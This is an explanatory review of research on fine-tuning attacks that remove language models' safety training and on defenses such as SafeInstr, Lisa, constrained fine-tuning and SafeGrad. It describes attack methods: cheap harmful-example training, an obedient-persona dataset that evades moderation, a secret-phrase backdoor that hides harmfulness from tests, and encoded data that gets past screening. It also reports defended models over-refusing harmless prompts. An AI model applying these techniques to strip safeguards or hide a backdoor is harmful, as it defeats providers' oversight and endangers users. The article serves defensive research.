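# Safety defenses for fine-tuning against adaptive attackers

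## Fine-tuning, safety training and attackers who adapt

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of examples, to fit it to a task, style or field. A bank might fine-tune a general model on its correspondence with customers, and a software firm might use its database queries. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety behavior, either deliberately or as an unnoticed side effect. Researchers have responded with a growing number of defenses. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list about forty in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, which they have since extended.

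People fine-tune a model either through a provider's fine-tuning service or by training a downloaded open-weight model themselves. With a service, users submit data through an API (a programming interface over the internet), and the provider trains the model and hosts the result. OpenAI began offering this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and change them. Experiments on open-weight models usually use Meta's Llama models.

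### How fine-tuning works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the training set. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective out. Each of the m examples has standing instructions s, a user message u and a target answer a, and the training looks for a change Δθ to the original parameters θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

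−log p(a₁ | s₁, u₁; θ + Δθ) − … − log p(aₘ | sₘ, uₘ; θ + Δθ)

Each term in the fine-tuning loss shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give the supplied answer. No term covers requests outside the training set, so the training doesn't penalize the model for answering one that it would have refused before.

Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. To use less, many users choose low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the two thin matrices have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries between them, or 0.4% as many. Using less memory helps attackers as well as honest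 users. By October 2023, one group had shown that LoRA was enough to remove a model's safeguards.

### Why safety training comes off

Safety alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Developers do this after pre-training, the first phase, in which the model learns language and facts, including harmful ones, from a large amount of text. They train the model on examples of good answers and refusals, and often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Users who later fine-tune the model adjust the same parameters, which explains why they can undo its safety training but not why so little fine-tuning is enough to do so.

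One cause of the erosion, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), is a training signal that rewards doing the task but not safety. Qi and colleagues add catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since training a model to oblige users works against training it to refuse them. As another explanation, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, review work suggesting that safety alignment mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer, so little prevents a harmful answer once the model gets past its usual opening refusal. They also cite a finding that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activations, and that removing this direction disables refusal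 completely.

Huang and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, using data that included a growing number of harmful examples. The more harmful examples they used, the worse the model fitted its original safety data. When they trained on harmful data alone, the model also came to fit harmful examples it had never seen. They suggest that the model was forgetting its alignment while recovering harmful knowledge from pre-training. The evidence is correlational and comes from one small model, and they offer these explanations only as plausible causes.

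### Ten examples, twenty cents

Malicious fine-tuning is further training meant to make an aligned model comply with harmful requests without losing its capabilities. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that a jailbreak interferes only while the model is answering, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

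Several groups reported the problem within weeks of one another in the autumn of 2023. Qi and colleagues showed it on a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. They wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. It rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after training on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, and to 91.8% with a hundred examples. As far as the researchers could tell, none of this training data set off OpenAI's checks. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

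They then repeated the experiment with no harmful intent. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers that a customer might well use, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. The Llama model's safety declined less, with final rates of 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

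GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, and the fine-tuning service has changed. Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and other large providers later began to filter training data, which restricts the plain version of the attack. But the underlying weakness persists in newer models. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on a harmless set of database queries. Its attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model fulfills, rose from 0% to 12.4%. The rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after training on 100 harmful examples.

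How much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training depends on the data. The same Llama 3 model ended at 7.6% after training on school mathematics and at 30.9% after training on summaries of conversations, while Huang and colleagues saw hardly any effect from sentiment classification. Even the worst of these results is far below what a deliberate attack achieves, so accidental erosion is an easier test of a defense than a deliberate attack.

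### Before, during and after

An alignment-stage defense is a safeguard the developer trains into the model before release, or before users can fine-tune it. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, describes the common method, in which developers add small perturbations, harmful examples or simulated fine-tuning steps to the alignment phase so that the result is harder to change with later training. TAR, for instance, simulates attacks during alignment and trains the model to remain bad at imitating harmful answers.

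A fine-tuning-stage defense acts during the user's training run, so whoever runs the training must apply it. Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds. The first keeps the model close to its aligned starting point. The second, which includes SafeInstr and Lisa, mixes safety examples into the training. The third changes the system prompt between training and use, and the fourth filters harmful examples out of the data.

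After fine-tuning, a provider can still test the model and withhold it, or try to repair it. Zhang and colleagues report that brief extra training on a single well-chosen refusal brought their Llama 3 model from 95.5% back to 0%. In their main comparison, the repair took a minute or two of computing time. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had recorded the assumption that realigning a model after every customer's request would cost too much. Testing is harder to rely on. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a secret phrase. The model's harmfulness rate on their standard test was 4.2%, which a provider might have let through, but with the phrase it was 63.3%.

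Control over these three points depends on how the model reaches its users.

| When the defense acts | Who controls it in a fine-tuning service | Who controls it with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | The provider | The developer, until release |
| During fine-tuning | The provider; the user supplies the data and sometimes a setting or two | Whoever downloaded the model |
| After fine-tuning | The provider, who also hosts the model | Whoever downloaded the model |

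A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can act at every stage. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. When a model's weights are open, the developer can act only before release. Attackers who run the training themselves can leave out any defense that works during fine-tuning, and they won't choose to repair the safeguards they have just removed. Qi and colleagues considered licenses that would require downstream developers to use a particular training method or pass safety checks, but conceded that such terms are hard to enforce against adversaries.

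That leaves the defenses the developer applied beforehand, which are alignment-stage defenses and filtering of the pre-training text. Huang and colleagues count filtering as a separate category. These defenses have to withstand training runs that their designers never saw. *Antibody* (2026) warns that a safeguard fixed in advance may lack the flexibility to handle long training or large updates.

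### What an adaptive attacker can choose

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and plans the attack around it. The attacker can vary the training data, how that data is disguised, the training objective and settings, and the amount of training.

Every attacker controls the fine-tuning data, even when using a fine-tuning service. The attacker therefore chooses the harmful share, which is the fraction of examples that teach compliance with harmful requests. It can range from none to all of them. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into the harmless database task, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was 96.7%, about the same as with the harmful examples alone. Carefully selected benign data can also do damage. Huang and colleagues describe two studies in which a selected subset of an ordinary dataset did more damage than the whole dataset, though less than openly harmful examples.

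An attacker has reason to disguise harmful fine-tuning data only if somebody inspects it, and nobody does when the attacker has the model's weights. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to take on a totally obedient identity. No moderation tool they tried flagged any of the examples, but fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Others have encoded harmful examples so that a screening model doesn't detect the harm. Undisguised harmful text sometimes gets through too. One moderation model that Huang and colleagues checked passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and rejected 3.64% of harmless ones.

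That attacker instead controls the training settings, including the size of each update and the choice between LoRA and full training. Two of the studies that Huang and colleagues review found that the protection from early defenses depended on the learning rate, the number of epochs or the form of the prompt. The attacker can also choose the training objective. Reinforcement learning and preference training can reward harmful answers as readily as good ones, but according to the same survey, most defenses address only supervised fine-tuning, the kind in the formula above.

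The attack budget is how much training the attacker does, counted in examples, steps or epochs. A larger budget does not always do more harm to undefended models, which fail almost at once. Qi and colleagues found their 100-example attack about equally effective across the numbers of epochs they tried, and longer training on Alpaca did not steadily increase the harm. But a defended model might resist an attack for fifty steps and fail at five hundred, so an experiment that stops at fifty would make the defense look successful.

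Published tests have mostly not varied these choices. Huang and colleagues reviewed the attack data used in about thirty defense papers. They found that all but a handful had tested only what they call vanilla attacks, which use unmodified harmful or benign examples, so few designers had tried to fool their own defense. Their count covers only the data, not settings or budget, so it may give too little credit to papers that varied those.

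### The standard from computer security

Computer security research assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. A defender has to commit to a design, which the attacker can study before acting. Good results against existing attacks therefore show little about how a defense will perform against attacks designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses for language models this way. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted their attacks to each design, used a lot of computation, and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Against one defense, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Human participants in a contest of more than 500 people also beat every defense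 included in it.

All of these attacks used prompts rather than fine-tuning, so the percentages don't directly measure how well fine-tuning defenses work. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, arguably more strongly, because an attacker who can train the model has more options than one who can only prompt it.

Real attackers are often lazy or poor, so one could fairly object that a safeguard that stops only those attackers is still worth having. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors a useful but limited component that can block unsophisticated attacks, but they refuse to call a defense secure if a day on a rented cluster of processors overcomes it. For fine-tuning, reporting the attack budget at which a defense fails can partly reconcile the two views, because readers can then judge whether that budget would deter the attackers they are worried about. Even then, testing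 cannot prove that no attack would succeed on a smaller budget.

### Harmfulness and capability

Evaluating these attacks and defenses takes two measurements. One is harmfulness, which is how far a model goes along with harmful requests. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate, but they differ over what counts as fulfilling a request. Huang and colleagues found that some papers used a moderation model, others used a GPT-4 judge with a five-point scale, and at least one only searched for set phrases. The StrongREJECT score, which a judge assigns from 0 to 1, rates how useful a response is to a harmful request, so an answer that agrees to help but gives nothing usable should score low. Results from different judges are not directly comparable.

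Capability is performance on ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It is broader than what Huang and colleagues call fine-tune accuracy, the score on the user's own task, which mainly helps a provider see whether a defense has made the product worse for honest customers. A successful attack must largely preserve capability. Suppose a model fulfills 2 of 100 harmful test requests and scores 60% on an exam with four options per question. After attack A, it fulfills 85 of the requests and scores 58%. After attack B, a crude judge counts 97 requests as fulfilled, but the model scores 26% on the exam, about what it would get by guessing. Asked how to forge a signature, it agrees to help, then repeats half a sentence until it runs out of room. Attack B scores higher on harmfulness but leaves the attacker with a useless model, while attack A produces a competent assistant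 for harmful work. Some alignment-stage defenses deliberately aim for B's outcome by preparing the model so that harmful training destroys its general ability.

Attacks on undefended models have so far looked like A. Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models wrote high-quality harmful answers, remained capable on harmless tasks and did slightly better on some of them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a mixed dataset, the model fulfilled 96.7% of harmful requests and scored 97.3 on the database task, compared with 98.3 for the version trained only on harmless data. A customer or provider who looked only at the task score would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

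## Mixing safety examples into the training data

In the simplest fine-tuning-stage defense, the provider leaves the user's data unchanged and adds harmful requests paired with refusals, so the fine-tuning loss also penalizes the model for failing to refuse. SafeInstr uses this method alone, while Lisa adds a schedule and a limit on how far the weights can move.

### SafeInstr: a few hundred refusals

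Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, studied how much safety data a model needs while it learns to follow instructions. Later papers call their method SafeInstr. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal, then reviewed the responses by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned three models on the combined data with LoRA.

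Without any safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the team checked. Harmfulness, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, started to fall with only 100 added safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The paper's main figure is 3% safety examples, or about 600. Adding safety examples barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. With 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B scored 77.09 on BoolQ, a reading test, compared with 77.16 without any, and 79.33 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, compared with 79.65.

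This is an attractive tradeoff for a provider worried about customers with harmless data. But the experiment differs from malicious fine-tuning because it used base models with no safety alignment to lose and included no harmful examples in the training data. It shows that a few hundred refusals can teach a model to refuse while it learns other things, but not whether they can outweigh examples that teach it to comply with harmful requests.

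The method can also make a model treat safe requests as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of these prompts as if they were harmful. The team suspected that the training set had too few harmless look-alikes for the model to learn the difference.

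### Lisa: alternating between safety data and user data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, started from the malicious case. (The same team wrote the survey of attacks and defenses.) They assume that some fraction of a user's upload is harmful and that the provider can't easily separate it from the rest. If w stands for the model's weights, f(w) for its loss on the provider's safety examples and h(w) for its loss on the user's data, the goal is to find the weights that minimize

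f(w) + h(w)

SafeInstr pursues the same goal by shuffling safety examples into the user's data. Huang and colleagues first tried alternating between the two, with some training steps on safety data and then some on user data. This helped only when the provider spent many steps on safety. They measured the result with a harmful score, the percentage of responses to harmful test requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe, which is roughly equivalent to the attack success rate. With a harmful share of 10%, the score was 51.6 without any safety steps, 48.4 when a tenth of the steps used safety data, and 46.0 when half did. The team suspected that the weights drifted too far during each long stretch of user data, undoing the safety steps.

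Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", adds a penalty on that drift. Each cycle has two phases:

1. Start from the weights wₜ that the last user phase produced. Train for K₁ steps on the safety data to reduce f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖². Call the result w̃ₜ₊₁.
2. Start from w̃ₜ₊₁. Train for K₂ steps on the user's data to reduce h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖². The result, wₜ₊₁, is the starting point of the next cycle.

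The expression between double bars is the distance between two sets of weights, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the user phase, the penalty pulls the weights back toward w̃ₜ₊₁ with a force of ρ times the distance they have moved, so moving them further takes a stronger push from the user's data. By default, ρ is 1 and each cycle has 100 safety steps and 900 user steps. The reference point moves after every phase, so the penalty limits drift within a phase but doesn't cap the total over many cycles.

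Huang and colleagues prove that, under some standard assumptions and with a large enough ρ, the procedure converges to a point where the gradients of f and h cancel out. This result guarantees stability but not the safety of the resulting model. If the user's data includes harmful examples, h rewards complying with harmful requests, so the model at that point is a compromise between safety and compliance.

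An ablation, which removes one component of Lisa at a time, suggests that most of the protection comes from the penalty. Averaged over fine-tuning data with harmful shares from 0% to 30%, the harmful score was 48.28 for ordinary fine-tuning, 46.12 with alternation alone and 39.58 with the full method. The penalty without any safety data gave the lowest score, 32.46, but accuracy on the user's task was 87.02%, compared with 94.75% for full Lisa.

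### When harmful examples outnumber refusals

A made-up example illustrates why the harmful share should matter to a defense of this kind. Suppose that a training set of 1,000 examples includes 30 refusals, or 3%, and that an attacker has contributed harmful examples whose prompts are so similar to those of the refusals that the model can't tell the two groups apart. Similar prompts now carry conflicting answers. For any of these prompts, the model complies with probability q and refuses with probability 1 − q. With H harmful examples and R refusals, the usual cross-entropy loss on them is

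−H log q − R log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −H/q + R/(1 − q), which is zero when q = H/(H + R). A model trained to the minimum therefore gives the two answers in the same proportions as its training data.

| Harmful share (illustration) | Harmful examples | Refusals | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| 30% | 300 | 30 | 91% |

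If the model always gives its most likely answer, it refuses every time until the share of harmful examples passes 3%, and then complies every time. The ordinary examples that make up the rest of the set don't appear in the formula, so adding more of them doesn't dilute the attack.

If Lisa runs 100 safety steps for every 900 user steps, the model sees more harmful examples than safety examples once roughly 11% of the user's data is harmful. Above that share, the drift penalty has to compensate for the shortage of safety examples.

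In real training, the refusal rate should change gradually with the ratio of safety examples to harmful ones, rather than jump at a threshold. An aligned model starts out refusing, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and real prompts differ enough that one group of examples only partly overrides the other.

### Scores at rising harmful shares

Two sets of experiments vary the share of harmful examples. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues aligned a Llama 2 7B base model with 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 user examples. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used SafeInstr and Lisa as baselines for their own defense, which edits conflicting updates. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which had already had safety training, on 1,000 user examples and gave each defense 100 safety examples. In both sets, the harmless examples were for classifying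 the sentiment of sentences. The table gives harmful scores, where lower is safer. The teams used different moderation models, so the Llama and Gemma columns are not directly comparable.

| Harmful share of user data | Llama 2 7B, no defense | Llama 2 7B, Lisa | Gemma 3 4B, no defense | Gemma 3 4B, SafeInstr | Gemma 3 4B, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 34.9 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 49.1 | 36.6 | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
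| 10% | 51.6 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| 15% | – | – | 53.0 | 24.2 | 36.5 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 32.7 | 43.3 |
| 25% | – | – | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 43.6 | – | – | – |
| 50% | 52.2 | 44.4 | – | – | – |
| 100% | 52.6 | 44.1 | – | – | – |

Lisa's harmful scores on Llama 2 look high even with no harmful training data because the model already scored 33.9 before any fine-tuning. The increase from that baseline is more informative. When 5% of the data was harmful, the score rose by 15.2 points without a defense and by 2.7 with Lisa, so Lisa prevented about four-fifths of the increase. At 30%, the increases were 19.7 and 9.7 points, so it prevented about half, and when all the data was harmful it prevented slightly less than half. Lisa's protection is therefore partial, and it weakens fastest over the range of harmful shares where an attacker can still pass as an ordinary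 customer.

On Gemma the decline is steeper. SafeInstr nearly eliminated harmful answers when 5% of the examples were harmful, but at 25% its score was 70% of the undefended model's. The scores rose steadily from 3.1 to 37.5, without the switch that the toy example predicts at 10%, where the harmful examples equal the 100 refusals in number. The scores also stayed well below the frequencies of the harmful answers. As the toy example predicts, though, SafeInstr's advantage shrank with each increase in the harmful share. Yi and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. They stayed low throughout at a 5% share but kept rising at 25%, so the final figure depends partly on when the run ended.

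Which of the two defenses works better depends on the model. On Llama 3 8B, Lisa averaged 50.16 over the five shares, barely better than the undefended model's 53.06, while SafeInstr averaged 31.58. Lisa did better on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, averaging 21.82 to SafeInstr's 30.26. These scores deserve some suspicion because they come from *SafeGrad*, which proposes a competing method, and a team proposing a new method has little reason to tune the old ones. A careless test of Lisa is less likely, though, because its lead author, Tiansheng Huang, is also an author of *SafeGrad*.

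With both defenses, Gemma's accuracy on sentiment classification stayed around 94% at every share, so a provider gets no more warning from accuracy than it would without a defense. Neither team measured capability on broader benchmarks.

Uploading more data also helps the attacker, even when the harmful share stays the same. When Huang and colleagues kept that share at 10% and increased the data from 1,000 examples to 5,000, Lisa's score rose from 34.8 to 40.2. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that more harmful examples also weaken a different defense, which freezes some of a model's layers. Llama 3.1 8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples, five of them harmful. It refused 8% to 14% with 15 harmful examples and at most 4% with 35. The paper concludes that freezing protects against a customer whose data accidentally includes a little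 harmful material, but not against anyone who chooses the harmful share.

### Adding more safety data

The provider can respond by adding more refusals. In the toy example, it would need more than 300 to outnumber the 300 harmful examples. But the provider doesn't know how many harmful examples an upload contains, so to keep refusals in the majority whatever the user sends, it would have to add at least as many refusals as there are examples in the upload. Honest customers would then pay for twice as much training, half of it on refusals.

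More safety training reduces the damage from a fixed attack. When Huang and colleagues raised Lisa's safety steps from 100 to 900 in every 1,000, with a 10% harmful share, the harmful score fell from 40.9 to 35.3, close to the model's starting score. Accuracy on the sentiment task dropped by less than half a point. However, this setting takes nine steps of safety training for each step on the user's data, and the provider must pay for this extra training for every customer. A stronger drift penalty (ρ = 10) reduced the harmful score nearly as much, to 36.3, again with little loss of accuracy. But sentiment classification is easy, and results were mixed on school mathematics, where the model has more to learn. With Llama 2 7B, Lisa at its default settings scored 17.9%, compared with 22.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, while Mistral 7B did slightly better with Lisa than without.

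None of these tests measured how often models refused harmless prompts, which was the drawback Bianchi and colleagues had found. Their model that refused harmless prompts most often had only one safety example for every ten ordinary ones. *DataRx* (2026) also reports that in three newer models fine-tuned on school mathematics, better safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests. Adding more safety examples didn't always make the models safer. Safety got worse as the proportion of examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful requests and answers, increased. A small number of examples from another dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper's tentative explanation is that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to those.

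*GR-SAP* (2026) reports a similar turning point. A 10% share of safety data worked best in most of its tests. As the share approached 30%, the harmful score of a Llama 3 model on a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.86 to 8.07 after training on one mathematics dataset, and from 0.62 to 4.54 after training on another. These scores are small compared with those in the table above, and the user data was harmless, so they don't show that extra refusals would make a model more harmful during an attack. Still, they are a reason not to assume that protection grows in proportion to the number of refusals.

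Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which Bianchi and colleagues thought were missing, reduces over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on difficult harmful prompts refused 74–84% of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks and about a third of plain harmless ones. Training with an equal number of harmless look-alikes lowered these rates to 30–51% and 14–17%, but raised the attack success rate on a jailbreak test from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the training and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another. This was dedicated safety training without customer data, so the over-refusal is probably more severe than a provider would see. Still, a model that refuses a third of harmless jailbreak-like prompts would annoy, for example, a customer who runs a service for security researchers.

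A provider could give suspect examples less weight instead of adding refusals. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on the sentiment task with 30% harmful data. The harmful score was 11.20 with plain mixing and 1.20 with weighting, which lowered accuracy by 0.37 points. The method identifies harmful examples by their loss, which tends to be higher than that of other examples. The paper argues that this holds whatever the attack, but an attacker who knew about the weighting would have a clear incentive to look for harmful examples without a higher loss.

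### What an informed attacker could change

None of these experiments tested an attacker who knew about the added safety data and planned around it. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks and wrote that they expected experts to find ways past their models. *GR-SAP* and *DataRx* tested the safety mix on ordinary mathematics data. Both Huang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples, but they took those examples from a public dataset without adapting them to the defense.

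Huang and colleagues also tried one attack with 100 benign examples that other researchers had selected from Alpaca. Lisa's harmful score stayed at 33.9, but the undefended model's rose only to 34.6, so there was almost nothing to defend against.

The choice of data may also have made the defenses look more effective than they are. Both teams drew the safety examples, the harmful training examples and the test requests from BeaverTails or an enriched version of it, so the refusals resembled the attack about as closely as a provider could hope. A real attacker picks the topics and phrasing, and if the provider's refusals cover different ones, the two groups of examples no longer compete directly. In the toy example, R would shrink toward zero for the prompts the attacker cares about, however many refusals the provider had added for other prompts.

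Even a change of grammar can weaken the protection. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on refusals of questions ("What's the worst insult?") and others on refusals of the corresponding instructions ("Compose a list of the worst insults"). Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on the instructions. A half-and-half mix protected about as well as instructions alone, so a provider can easily cover a variation it anticipates, but it can't anticipate all of them.

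Safety after fine-tuning also depends on the text wrapped around a prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on school mathematics made it less safe when it was tested with the same prompt template used in training. Using a different template at test time often avoided much of the damage. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) found a related effect in GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning it on questions about physical common sense did not raise the attack success rate when the prompts were plain, but did when they followed any of three other styles, including one that assigned the model an obedient persona.

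Both results suggest that fine-tuned models can tie their behavior to the form of a prompt as well as its content. This is a problem for any defense that works by adding refusals, because the model could refuse requests in the form that the provider trained and tested while complying with requests in the form that the attacker trained. Adding more refusals in the provider's format would do little to prevent this. Qi and colleagues produced similar behavior in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included a secret phrase.

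## Limiting how far training can move the model

Lisa limits all changes to the weights in the same way, whether they teach the model to classify sentiment or to stop refusing harmful requests. Other defenses that also act during fine-tuning try to restrict only the changes that threaten safety, so that honest customers can still train the model for their own tasks.

### Protecting the first words of a response

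Aligned models begin most refusals with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Even without safety training, a model that starts to refuse usually continues.

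The first few tokens of an answer can also lead an aligned model to comply with a harmful request. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model completed 42.1% of such answers harmfully. They also compared the model's predictions at each token before and after safety training, and found that the training had changed mainly the first few positions. They call this shallow safety alignment.

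Malicious fine-tuning also changes the model most at those positions. An aligned model considers the opening of a harmful answer very unlikely, so the opening has a high loss and produces a large gradient, which leads to a large change in the weights. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six.

Constrained fine-tuning, the defense that Qi and colleagues propose, makes the opening harder to change. Let pₜ be the probability that the model in training assigns to token t of a supplied answer, and qₜ the probability that the original aligned model assigns to it. The loss for one answer is the sum over all its tokens of

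−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ/qₜ))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. When βₜ is close to zero, the loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus a constant. When βₜ is large, the loss penalizes the model for making a token less likely than the original model did, but barely falls if the model makes the token more likely.

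The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Each token contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight, which works out as

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ/qₜ)^βₜ)

At the start of training, pₜ equals qₜ and every weight is 1, so the first step is ordinary fine-tuning. The weight then shrinks as a token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights:

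| Increase in the token's probability | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 48% | 2% | 89% |
| 100 times | 18% | 0.02% | 77% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 0.0002% | 67% |

Suppose the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. For the model to comply reliably, fine-tuning has to make that word several thousand times more likely, and the training signal fades long before then. A customer's harmless examples rarely need such a large change, because the original model already gives their openings a fairly high probability. The weight on the training signal never reaches zero, however, so the constraint slows the attack without ruling it out.

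The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on three kinds of malicious data and three kinds of harmless data. Before fine-tuning, the rate was below 2% for all the models.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, constrained | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary | Gemma 1.1 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
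| Secret phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Honest customers would lose little on most of these tasks. The exception is school mathematics on Llama, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. Gemma did as well with the constraint as without it.

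### SafeGrad: removing the part that conflicts

SafeGrad looks at the direction of an update instead of the position of a token. At each step, Yi and colleagues compute one gradient from the user's data, gᵤ, and another from the provider's safety examples, gₛ. If the dot product of the two is negative, following the user's gradient would make the model worse on the safety examples. SafeGrad then subtracts the part of the user's gradient that points against safety:

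g′ᵤ = gᵤ − (gᵤ · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖²) gₛ

The model's update uses g′ᵤ + ρgₛ, where ρ is 1 by default. When the gradients don't conflict, the user's gradient stays as it is.

For example, a model with only two weights might have a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a user gradient of (−3, 4). Adding them, which is roughly what SafeInstr does by mixing the data, gives (−2, 4) and moves the first weight against safety. SafeGrad first reduces the user gradient to (0, 4) and then adds the safety gradient, which gives (1, 4) and keeps the user's whole change to the second weight.

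SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full set of token probabilities on the safety prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With ten safety examples, this version had a harmful score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for a version trained on the text of the refusals.

On Gemma 3 4B, SafeGrad's harmful score was 3.3 when 5% of the user's examples were harmful and 4.2 when 25% were. Over the same range, SafeInstr and Lisa lost most of their protection. SafeGrad's accuracy on sentiment classification averaged 93.7%, about half a point below ordinary fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that it used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning. The version trained on refusal text lowered this to about two times, but its harmful score was 11.7 instead of 4.4 when 20% of the examples were harmful.

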